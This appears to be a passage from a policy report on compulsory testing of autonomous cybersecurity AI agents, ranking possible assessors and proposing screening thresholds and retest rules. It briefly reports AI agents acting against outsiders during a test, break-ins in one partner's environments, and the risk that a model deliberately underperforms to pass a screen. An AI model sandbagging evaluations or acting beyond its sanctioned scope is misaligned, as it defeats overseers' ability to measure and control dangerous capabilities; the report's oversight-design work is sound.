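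Hacking ability is easier to check because a second laboratory can run the same model on the same cyber range and compare the scores. A law should therefore require the assessor to run its own tests instead of only reading the developer's account. Some details would remain secret because a full record of a successful attack would help attackers, but a government body could read the complete version.

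### Ranking the assessors

The table lists the candidates from most to least suitable for running the decisive test of hacking ability.

| Assessor | Skill | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute, such as AISI or CAISI | High | High, but only by agreement | Good, but relies on developers' goodwill | Weeks | Publishes many results |
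| Accredited private body, such as Irregular or METR | High, but such bodies are scarce | Whatever the developer allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Days to weeks | Good if a regulator can withdraw its licence |
| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | High | Highest on real threats | Independent of developers but not of government | Up to 30 days under the June order | Poor |
| Regulator, such as the AI Office | Still growing | Can demand it | Good | Probably slow | Courts can overturn its decisions |
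| Developer | Highest on its own model | Complete | None | Fastest | Weak without outside checks |

A civilian institute is best placed to do the testing, provided a statute gives it a right of access so that it doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. It would also need supervision, because AISI's agents acted against outsiders in a test for which it had deliberately given them internet access, as Anthropic points out. An institute could not test every commercial agent, so private bodies would have to do the routine testing.

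Private bodies can test quickly, but speed has drawbacks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR was not paid for the work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it acknowledges others, such as its staff's social ties to employees of AI companies and its shared offices with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

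Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A laboratory that depends on contracts from two or three developers would not meet that standard. The institute could solve much of this problem by choosing the laboratory for each test and paying it from a levy on developers. It should also divide the work among several laboratories, because all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by one partner.

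An intelligence agency knows how real attackers work, but it has its own conflict of interest. The NSA could spy using the flaws that a model finds, so it has a reason to keep them secret. The outside research centres that Liu proposes would catch some of the agency's mistakes but leave it in charge of the threshold. The agency would be more useful supplying secret test material to a civilian institute.

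A regulator ranks low as a tester because it has too few specialists, but it should decide what happens after the test. If it also ran the test, it would have to defend its own measurements whenever a company appealed. The developer ranks last because it gains from a lenient result, but it still has to run the earliest tests because nobody else can watch a model throughout training.

### Three designs for a compulsory test

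A single test for every autonomous cybersecurity system would be the easiest to explain, and sellers could not avoid it by relabelling their products. It would also waste a lot of money. A hospital's patching agent would have to attack a simulated company network, which would not show whether the agent disables the hospital's scanners, and a firm with 12 employees would pay as much for testing as OpenAI.

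Capability-based testing would start with a cheap screening test and reserve the full evaluation for systems that do well on it. The screening test should count partial progress, because a system can come close to a dangerous ability without completing a single attack. A rule based only on completed attacks would have cleared Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's main range without ever finishing. A threshold of 16 steps would have sent it and Kimi K3 (17 steps) for full testing and exempted GLM-5.2 (11 steps).

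Ten such attempts cost about $850 at Opus 4.6 prices. A firm that rents its model could rely on the developer's results for the model and pay only to test what its own scaffold adds. However, a dangerous system could pass the screen if its scaffold is poor or its model deliberately does badly. The assessor would need to try the best public scaffold as well as the seller's own.

Lighter duties for defensive products would get useful tools to hospitals sooner. However, the frameworks in the NCSC's report also began as tools for defenders, so a seller's description of its product proves very little. The duties should depend on what the product can technically do:

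- A tool that only monitors a network and raises alerts needs a check of its own security.
- An agent that installs patches or disconnects machines also needs a test of how often it breaks things.
- An agent that writes exploits or enters other machines needs a capability evaluation, even if the seller calls it defensive.

Combining capability levels with these lighter duties would spare most small sellers the $80,000 bill without exempting the tools that attackers most want. The screening result would determine how closely testers examine a system's attacking ability, and the product's powers would determine which other tests it needs.

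### When to test again

A test result describes one model, with one set of tools, at one time. Small firms could not afford to repeat every test after every update, but testing only once would have missed the gains in the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows a possible middle course.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same model | The screen, then the full test if the score rises materially |
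| Tools that let the system run code, use passwords or reach more machines | The full test |
| New scaffold, longer memory or a larger token budget | The screen, with the new set-up |
| Removal of human approval | Tests for harmful mistakes |
| Changes to billing or appearance | Nothing, but the seller keeps a record |
| Six months without a test | The screen, with the best public scaffold |

The six-month rule covers systems that have not changed. The models in Loui's account were old, and newer scaffolds made them dangerous. Sellers cannot be expected to notice every scaffold that other people build, and an open-weight model may have no seller, so the institute should run these screens itself.

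Assessors should compare each new version with the last fully tested one. Otherwise a developer could release a series of small improvements, none of which looks important by itself. A model that gained one step a month on AISI's range would go from 11 steps to 16 in five months.

Assessors would also need to run enough attempts to notice a change. About 60 attempts with each version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The results for the old version would already be on file, so only the new attempts would add to the cost, about $5,100 at $85 each.

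Compulsory testing does not work if a seller that rents its model from a developer does not know that the model has changed. The law should therefore require the developer to announce new versions in advance and keep the old version available until the seller has finished its tests.
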